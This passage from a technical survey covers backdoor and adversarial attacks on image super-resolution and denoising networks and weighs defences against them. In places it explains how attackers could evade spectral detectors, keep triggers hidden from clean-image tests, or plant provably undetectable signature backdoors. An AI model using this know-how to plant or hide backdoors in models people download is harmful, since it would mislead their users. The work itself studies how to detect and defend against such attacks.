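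A triggered backdoor can pass both kinds of test because the tester's pictures lack the trigger. Jiang and colleagues' I2I backdoor against classifiers hardly changed accuracy on such pictures. AdvSR can't stay hidden this way because it has no trigger and the tester would use photographs of warplanes.

The same difference matters once the model is in use. The attacker behind a triggered backdoor chooses when it acts and can keep it inactive for years. AdvSR misleads the classifier about warplanes from the first day, and the attacker can't switch it off during an inspection. Anyone who looks at the enlarged picture will see a plane that the software has labelled a lorry. If nobody looks, the attack keeps working without further effort from the attacker, and a missed warplane may leave no record of the error.

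Testing the whole pipeline works only if the tester has pictures of the targeted class. The tester of a system meant to find warplanes can safely be assumed to have them. An attacker might instead target something the tester probably has few pictures of, such as one rare type of aircraft within a broader class. The SR network would then have to recognise that type from a small, blurred picture, and it is not known whether it could.

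### Traces in the high frequencies

Another way to look for an attacked model is to examine its output for the pattern that misleads the classifier. Reid and colleagues planned detectors of this kind in 2025, using image statistics and spectral features, which measure a picture's frequencies, among other signs. A Fourier transform, like the DCT, writes the picture as a sum of waves, and |X(u, v)|² is the power of the wave with frequency u in one direction and v in the other. The radially averaged power spectral density ignores the direction of the waves:

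P(k) = average of |X(u, v)|² over all u and v with √(u² + v²) ≈ k

This reduces a 256 × 256-pixel image to a curve of about 128 numbers, with broad shading at low k and fine detail at high k.

In September 2026, researchers reported that this curve can help tell AdvSR models from clean ones. They trained XGBoost on it, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by those before it. In most of their comparisons, including tests across different SR architectures, this detector worked better than those that use the magnitude or phase of the Fourier spectrum. The high frequencies were the most informative part of the curve.

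That fits how AdvSR works. The low-resolution input determines the scene's shapes and colours fairly closely, so changing them would increase the SR part of the loss. Fine detail is missing from the input, and even a clean network gets much of it wrong, so a misleading pattern adds least to the loss there. The false colours in the twenty-class experiment show that AdvSR doesn't always confine its changes to fine detail.

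A detector of this kind learns from examples, so whoever builds it needs outputs from attacked models as well as clean ones. A user checking a downloaded model has to run pictures through it, but may not need pictures of the attacked class. That would be an advantage over testing the pipeline, which requires pictures of the right class. In the twenty-class experiment, SwinIR's average PSNR fell by 5.5 dB over all the test pictures. The warplanes alone couldn't have lowered the average that far even if they had come out as pure noise, so the network must also have left artefacts in other pictures. The five-class SwinIR lost hardly any quality, so it is less certain that pictures of other classes would reveal that attack.

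High-frequency content also varies between clean models. A network trained with a perceptual or adversarial loss adds more fine texture than one trained only on pixel error, and a network trained to help an object detector, like that of Haris and colleagues, might add patterns much like AdvSR's for a harmless reason. A clean baseline of the same architecture would make an unusual curve easier to interpret. Networks trained to help a classifier would be a particularly good test of whether a detection method responds to the attack or to any training that involved a classifier.

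An attacker who expects a spectral check can also train the network to evade it. Both Oak Ridge papers propose adding frequency constraints to make the attack harder to see, and the same constraints could keep P(k) close to the curve of a clean network. P(k) discards the direction and position of the waves, so many different patterns produce the same curve, and some of them might still mislead a classifier. A detector's results on the existing AdvSR models are therefore weak evidence of how it would do against such an attacker. Hiding the pattern better would not help the attacker against a test of the whole pipeline, because that test counts misclassified warplanes.

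## What clean-image tests, inspection and defences would catch

Unlike AdvSR, a triggered backdoor can pass any test on ordinary pictures. A network that returns the attacker's picture when the trigger is present, and otherwise returns exactly what a clean network would, gets the same score as the clean network on any test set without triggers, however large.

A test without failures limits how often the backdoor can fire by accident. If the network never outputs the attacker's picture on N ordinary test pictures, then with 95% confidence it does so on fewer than about 3/N of similar pictures. For a thousand pictures, the limit is 0.3%, which an attacker can easily stay under. For example, a trigger that fixes the lowest bit of 100 chosen pixel values would occur by chance in about one picture in 10³⁰.

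### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove a much stronger version of this for classifiers. They use digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can create. The attacker takes any classifier and adds a step that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives its usual one. The attacker can sign any input by changing it slightly. As long as the signature scheme is secure, a tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

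A tester who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can hide a backdoor from such a tester, but their proof covers only much simpler models. In the random Fourier features method, the developer draws a model's first layer at random and trains only the last. An attacker can plant a backdoor by drawing the first layer from a slightly different distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no feasible test can tell the two distributions apart, even with access to the weights and the training data. A similar result holds for some networks with a single random hidden layer.

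These proofs don't cover networks that output pictures. The signature construction would probably carry over, since a network could respond to a valid signature with a chosen picture as easily as with a chosen label. The result about readable weights doesn't apply to networks like SwinIR or ESRGAN, which learn all their layers. The published attacks on restoration networks don't use signatures, so their backdoors can activate by accident, as BadRefSR's apparently did on comics without its warp trigger.

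### Quality lost on ordinary pictures

Testing on clean images can still catch a backdoor that damages ordinary results. The table shows how each backdoored model's results on clean images differ from a clean model's. For attacks with several triggers, it uses the attacker's own trigger or the one that worked best.

| Attack | Network | Change on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights, 2019 | DeRaindrop Net | −1.56% of PSNR |
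| Traffic signs, 2019 | RCAN | −0.18% of PSNR |
| Image compression, 2023 | Cheng-Anchor | −0.23 dB, files 5% smaller |
| AS-FIBA | HiFaceGAN | NIQE +0.65 on one set (worse) |
| I2I backdoor, denoising | Five networks | −0.011 to +0.007 SSIM |
| I2I backdoor, super-resolution | Five networks | −0.018 to +0.008 SSIM |
| BadRefSR, filter | MASA-SR | −0.83 dB |
| BadRefSR, filter | TTSR | −1.94 dB |
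| BadSR | Five networks | −0.05 to −0.19 dB |
| StegaStamp trigger | InstructPix2Pix | −0.063 similarity to the original |
| AdvSR, five classes | SRCNN, EDSR, SwinIR | −0.60, −1.19 and +0.25 dB |
| AdvSR, twenty classes | SRCNN, EDSR, SwinIR | −2.7 to −6.5 dB |

The test sets and measures differ too much for a ranking. Several of these losses are no larger than the differences between models without backdoors, so whether a tester would notice them depends on the number of images and what the tester can compare them with.

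### How many pictures a tester needs

Duba-Sullivan and colleagues report how much the scores vary from picture to picture, which makes it possible to work this out for AdvSR. In the five-class experiment, the clean EDSR averaged 27.50 dB over 250 pictures, with a standard deviation of 5.06 dB. The attacked EDSR averaged 26.31 dB, with a standard deviation of 3.84 dB. If the two averages came from separate sets of pictures, the standard error of their difference would be

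√( (5.06² + 3.84²) / 250 ) ≈ 0.40 dB

The 1.19 dB gap is about three standard errors. If the two models were equally good, a random choice of pictures would produce a gap that large about three times in a thousand, so a tester with both models would have good evidence that they differ.

A tester can do better by running the same pictures through both models and comparing their scores on each picture. Most of the variation in scores comes from the pictures, since a brick wall is harder to enlarge than a clear sky, and taking differences cancels this variation. How much cancels depends on the correlation between the two models' scores, which the paper doesn't give. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error would fall to about 0.15 dB, and 35 pictures would be enough to make the gap three standard errors.

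The choice of measure matters even more. The average LPIPS of the EDSR outputs rose from 0.13 to 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for both models. This gap is about 18 standard errors, so about seven pictures per model would show it as clearly as 250 show the drop in PSNR. For SwinIR, PSNR and SSIM do not reveal the backdoor, but LPIPS rose from 0.12 to 0.14. That is about 4.5 standard errors, though the true gap could be from about 2 to 7 because the averages are rounded to two decimals.

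A tester without a clean baseline has only the attacked EDSR's score of 26.31 dB, which doesn't look suspicious. A clean SRCNN scored 26.59 dB on the same pictures, so the tester might conclude that this EDSR is just mediocre. Published scores don't help much either, because they depend heavily on the test pictures. In the BadSR experiments, a clean EDSR scored 30.51 dB on one standard test set and 27.02 dB on another. In the AdvSR experiments, the clean EDSR scored 0.65 dB less on the twenty-class pictures than on the five-class ones.

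AdvSR starts from published weights, so a tester who knows which ones can run the original model on the same pictures as a baseline. If the attacker presents the model as a new architecture or says he trained it on private data, the tester has to train a clean version. That version will differ somewhat even from an honest copy, because no two training runs give the same network. The standard errors above cover only the choice of pictures, not the variation between training runs. A significant gap shows that the two models differ, but the reason could be a different training set or loss rather than a backdoor.

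BadSR's average loss of 0.10 dB is harder to detect. If scores vary by 4 dB from picture to picture, two separate test sets would need about 29,000 pictures each for the loss to reach three standard errors. Testing both models on the same pictures might cut this to a few hundred, assuming the differences between their scores vary by about 0.5 dB. Even if a test detected the loss, an ordinary change in training could explain it.

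### A visible patch that scores as stealthy

A person who looks at the input may notice the trigger, and the attack papers mostly judge this risk with image measures. Jiang and colleagues compared marked pictures with their originals using LPIPS (lower means more alike):

| Trigger | CSet8 | Set14 | ImageNet | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 0.0071 | 0.0041 | 0.0040 | 0.0051 |
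| Colour shift | 0.0087 | 0.0257 | 0.0229 | 0.0198 |
| Blended target image | 0.0328 | 0.0107 | 0.0181 | 0.0202 |
| UAP | 0.0317 | 0.0342 | 0.0413 | 0.0280 |
| Reflection | 0.0134 | 0.0327 | 0.0427 | 0.0294 |
| Filter | 0.0195 | 0.0381 | 0.0458 | 0.0316 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0568 | 0.0506 | 0.0714 | 0.0785 |

The corner patch has the best (lowest) LPIPS score on all four sets, between a tenth and a quarter of the UAP's, even though it is the only trigger listed that a viewer could point to. Jiang and colleagues suggest that LPIPS may be less sensitive to local, meaningless changes.

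Averaging over positions explains much of this, because the patch covers only 1/64 of a 128 × 128 picture. If the whole difference lay inside the patch, a score of 0.0040 would mean a distance of about 0.26 there, six times the UAP's score on the same pictures. This estimate is rough, because a patch also changes the network's features slightly beyond its edges. As with PSNR, checking the largest distance at any position as well as the mean would help to find a local trigger.

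Jiang and colleagues conclude that all the triggers are highly stealthy because every score is below 0.08. They don't explain this limit, and the patch shows that a trigger can score low and still be easy to see. A test with human viewers could show whether people notice the triggers, but the papers on AS-FIBA, the I2I backdoor, BadRefSR, BadSR and AdvSR don't report one.

Li, Chen and Chen (2026) did include such a test in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, a study of classifiers. They compared a visible BadNets patch with their own trigger, which compresses some squares of a checkerboard more heavily than others. The score appears to be the share of pictures that viewers misjudged, as in the WaNet test on which they modelled theirs. It was 8.3% for the patch and 52.4% for the checkerboard, the latter about what guessing would give. The SSIM between marked and original pictures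 was 0.916 for the patch and 0.965 for the checkerboard, so even a trigger that viewers usually noticed had a fairly high SSIM. The pictures were only 64 × 64 pixels, and the checkerboard might be easier to see in larger ones.

Li and colleagues trained a simple detector on the pictures' frequencies, and it found some of what the viewers missed. Its balanced accuracy was 71.0% on the fine checkerboard and 86.9% on a coarser one, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector trained on the fine checkerboard reached only 60.5% on the coarser one and 52.5% on a different attack, so a defender would need training examples with a trigger similar to the attacker's.

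### Checking the training pairs

A developer who collects ready-made super-resolution pairs can shrink each target and compare the result with the supplied input. The BadRefSR and BadSR papers don't report testing this check, so what follows is inferred from their published figures. If the developer knows exactly how the dataset's makers shrank the images, the shrunken target and the input should match almost perfectly in an untampered pair.

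Comparing the shrunk target with the input would expose BadRefSR at once, because the two show different scenes. Their PSNR would be around 6 to 9 dB, judging by how normal MASA-SR outputs compare with the attacker's photograph. The same comparison would expose the bug picture in the I2I backdoor if anyone saw its training pairs.

The false traffic signs in the 2019 attack would create a mismatch in only one place. A whole-image average could hide it, so the developer should look at the largest local difference. A rain remover is harder to check because removing raindrops makes the output differ from the input in many places, and a false traffic light would be one more difference.

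A blurred target like AS-FIBA's could pass inspection because it looks nearly the same as its input at a small size. To catch it, the developer would also have to check that each target contains more detail than its input. This matters only if someone poisons a public dataset with such targets.

BadSR is a closer case. Its altered targets differ from the correct pictures by about 9 grey levels at a typical pixel. Shrinking a target by a factor of four in each direction averages about 16 pixels into one, which would reduce the difference to about 2 levels if the added texture behaves like random grain. Broader structure in the texture would be reduced less. The trigger also changes the input, typically by perhaps 5 levels. Together, these changes give a mismatch of 5 or 6 levels between the shrunken target and the input, or a PSNR of about 33 dB.

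A mismatch of several grey levels between input and target would stand out in a dataset where clean pairs match exactly, such as one made by standard bicubic downscaling. BadSR might pass if clean pairs also differ by several grey levels, for example because someone saved the inputs as JPEGs, added noise to them, or photographed each scene with two cameras. The developer would then have to set a looser threshold for flagging mismatches. A developer who knows the downscaling method can avoid this problem by regenerating the inputs from the targets.

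### Cleaning the input

Someone who has only the finished model can try to damage the trigger before the input image reaches the network. Jiang and colleagues tried compressing the inputs and reducing their bit depth, the number of bits that store each colour value. Their most precise measurements come from a demonstration of message hiding, in which a backdoored DPIR returns a secret picture. The output's SSIM with that picture was 0.989 with untreated inputs, 0.972 at a compression setting of 60%, and 0.942 at 40%. With 4 bits per colour value instead of 8, it was still 0.981.

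Most of the UAP survives when an image is reduced to four bits per channel. The 16 remaining values are about 17 grey levels apart, and the UAP changes a pixel by at most 15 or 20 levels. But rounding to the nearest value changes a typical pixel by only about 5 levels, and these changes are fairly random, whereas the UAP is a fixed pattern covering the whole picture.

The triggers for image compressors are much fainter, at about 1.3 levels, and JPEG did far more damage to them, although reducing the bit depth did not. Yu and colleagues found that the 2023 file-size trigger still produced 6.05 bits per pixel on AE-Hyperprior with 5-bit colour, compared with 6.21 untreated. Rounding to 5 bits changes a typical pixel by more than the trigger does, but it spreads the error over all frequencies, while the trigger uses only 16 in each patch. JPEG discards information frequency by frequency, which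 probably explains why it works better.

Cleaning the input also harms a restoration network's output more than a classifier's. A classifier can still recognise a dog in a slightly blurred picture, but a network that enlarges a damaged picture may enlarge the damage too. Jiang and colleagues report that compression consistently reduced the quality of ordinary outputs more than it weakened the backdoor.

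Guo and colleagues tested the same two treatments on BadSR, but applied them to the training inputs before training new networks. With reduced bit depth, the attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time on every network. With JPEG compression, the success rate declined as the quality setting fell, and it dropped markedly on ESRGAN. These results show that a network can learn a trigger from processed data, but not whether a user could block a backdoor already in a finished model by compressing each picture first.

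### Compression before training

Li and colleagues studied classifiers trained on pictures that had all been through lossy compression, as pictures in a downloaded dataset often have. Their results are a counterweight to the robustness claims for restoration networks. Using a learned compressor, they tested several attacks that are known to work on uncompressed pictures. They then let the attacker choose how the compressor distributed its bits over each picture, so that it preserved the parts containing the trigger:

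| Attack on a ResNet-18 classifier | Success after compression | Success when the attacker controls compression |
|---|---|---|
| FTrojan, CIFAR-10 | 12.5% | 94.9% |
| BppAttack, CIFAR-10 | 44.2% | 96.2% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 77.6% | 98.4% |
| SAA, traffic signs | 10.0% | 45.2% |
| *Narcissus*, traffic signs | 17.3% | 50.3% |

FTrojan's 12.5% is barely above the 10% expected by chance on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the triggers' reliance on high frequencies, which compression tends to remove. WaNet's warp moves larger structures and survives compression better.

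An attacker who controls the compression can regain most of this, but a developer can undo the gain by saving the pictures again. Recompressing them as JPEGs at the usual quality of 75 reduced FTrojan's success rate on traffic signs to 17.9%. The checkerboard trigger, which Li and colleagues designed for compression, still succeeded 88.9% of the time with the fine pattern and 95.7% with the coarse one.

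It is uncertain how far this applies to super-resolution. BadSR's attacker also optimises a faint pattern pixel by pixel, which could make the trigger just as fragile, but the trigger mostly survived JPEG compression in tests by Guo and colleagues. Restoration developers also have a reason to avoid lossy files, because a network trained on JPEG targets would learn to reproduce the compression artefacts. Lossless files preserve any trigger they contain.

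### Fine-tuning on clean pictures

A user may also retrain a downloaded model on trusted pictures, hoping that it will forget the backdoor. Jiang and colleagues did this for 50 passes with 10% of the original training set, which would be about 40 pictures for the denoisers:

| Denoiser | Clean SSIM before | Clean SSIM after | Similarity to the bug before | Similarity to the bug after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
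| DPIR | 0.8939 | 0.8948 | 0.9991 | 0.9985 |
| SCUNet | 0.8753 | 0.8851 | 0.9986 | 0.9980 |
| MPRNet | 0.9151 | 0.9161 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| MIRNet | 0.9060 | 0.9058 | 0.9994 | 0.9994 |
| ESRGAN | 0.9086 | 0.9037 | 0.9992 | 0.9985 |

Further training on clean pictures left the backdoor practically intact. The loss on clean pictures doesn't depend on how the network handles triggered ones, so it doesn't directly penalise the backdoor. The network had also seen these pictures before and already denoised them well, so the gradients and weight changes were small. New pictures or a higher learning rate might disturb the backdoor more, but might also make the network worse at denoising clean pictures.

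Fine-tuning even helped the attacker in one case, raising SCUNet's score by 0.0098 to slightly above the clean baseline of 0.8839. An attacker could fine-tune the model before publishing it and so remove some of the evidence that a clean-input test might find.

### STRIP and a simpler check on the output

Jiang and colleagues also tried STRIP, a defence that mixes other pictures into an input and checks whether the results stay constant. They mixed a suspect picture with each of 400 clean ones, ran the mixtures through DPIR, and used LPIPS to compare each output with the output for the unmixed picture. The distances for clean and triggered pictures had very similar distributions, so STRIP couldn't tell the two apart. They had expected small distances for a triggered picture, because every output would show the bug.

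They explain that mixing destroys the UAP, so the bug no longer appears. But the output for the unmixed picture still shows the bug, so its distances from the mixtures' outputs should be unusually large, and a test that flagged large distances as well as small ones might then work. The similar distributions suggest that even a clean picture differs so much from its mixtures that the bug adds little to the LPIPS distance.

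A restoration network allows a more direct check, because its output should resemble its input. After super-resolution, a user can shrink the output and compare it with the original small picture. This would expose a bug, a hat or BadRefSR's fixed photograph, even if the user knew nothing about the trigger. The same comparison works for a denoiser after slight blurring. Again, this is reasoning, not a published result. The check would not catch an output that looks right but misleads a classifier, and it would probably miss AS-FIBA's blurred faces, which match their inputs when shrunk.

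### Why Neural Cleanse needs classes

Neural Cleanse, a well-known defence for classifiers, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign any picture to that class. Making the classifier label every picture "cat" normally takes a large patch, but if "cat" is the attacker's target, the small trigger is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore flags any class that needs a much smaller patch than the others.

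A restoration network has no list of classes to try. The attacker's target could be any picture, and the defender has no set of other targets for comparing patch sizes. Spectral Signatures, another defence for classifiers, has a similar problem because it looks for training examples whose internal features differ from those of others with the same label, and in a restoration dataset nearly every example has its own target.

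A defender could instead search for a faint pattern that makes the outputs for different pictures nearly identical, without knowing what the common output will be. Jiang and colleagues took at most about two minutes per network to find the UAP, though they knew the target. Such a search might find a backdoor with one fixed output, but it would not work against AS-FIBA or BadSR, whose outputs depend on the input. Abbasi and colleagues note in their survey that methods for reconstructing triggers work on reusable patches but struggle with triggers that vary from picture to picture. They also warn that defences for classifiers don't automatically work for detectors or for models that label every pixel.

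Guo and colleagues describe research on defences for super-resolution as limited. They and Jiang's group tested only methods that come from work on classifiers. The spectral detector for AdvSR is one exception to this pattern, but its examples come from attacks without a trigger.

### Classifiers that resist perturbations

When the attacker's real aim is to mislead a classifier, the user can protect the classifier and leave the denoiser alone. One way is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on pictures with added patterns meant to fool it. Jiang and colleagues did this with patterns of up to 4 grey levels and then repeated the I2I attack. They conclude that adversarial training weakens the attack but can't fully stop it. It also lowered the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 2.8 points.

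The defence may have worked better than that. If the reported success rates include ordinary mistakes, most of what remains after adversarial training is ordinary error. This is the calculation for the DPIR denoiser, assuming that each classifier lost 2.8 points:

| Classifier | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Estimated ordinary errors | Remainder, in points |
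|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72.5% | 38.6% | 31% | 7 |
| VGG19 | 85.9% | 46.2% | 37% | 9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 74.9% | 41.1% | 38% | 3 |

If the success rates include ordinary mistakes, subtracting those mistakes leaves 0 to 9 points across the five denoisers with adversarial training, compared with 38 to 51 points without it. The defence would then remove most of the attack's effect. But the attack may still be fairly strong if the success rates mostly leave out ordinary mistakes.

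Adversarial training helped detectors less. It cut the attack's success rate from 68–87% to 45–60% and lowered mean average precision on ordinary pictures by about 3.1 points. Jiang and colleagues computed the misleading patterns against classifiers and detectors that had not been adversarially trained. An attacker who expects this defence could compute them against an adversarially trained model, which might make the defence less effective.
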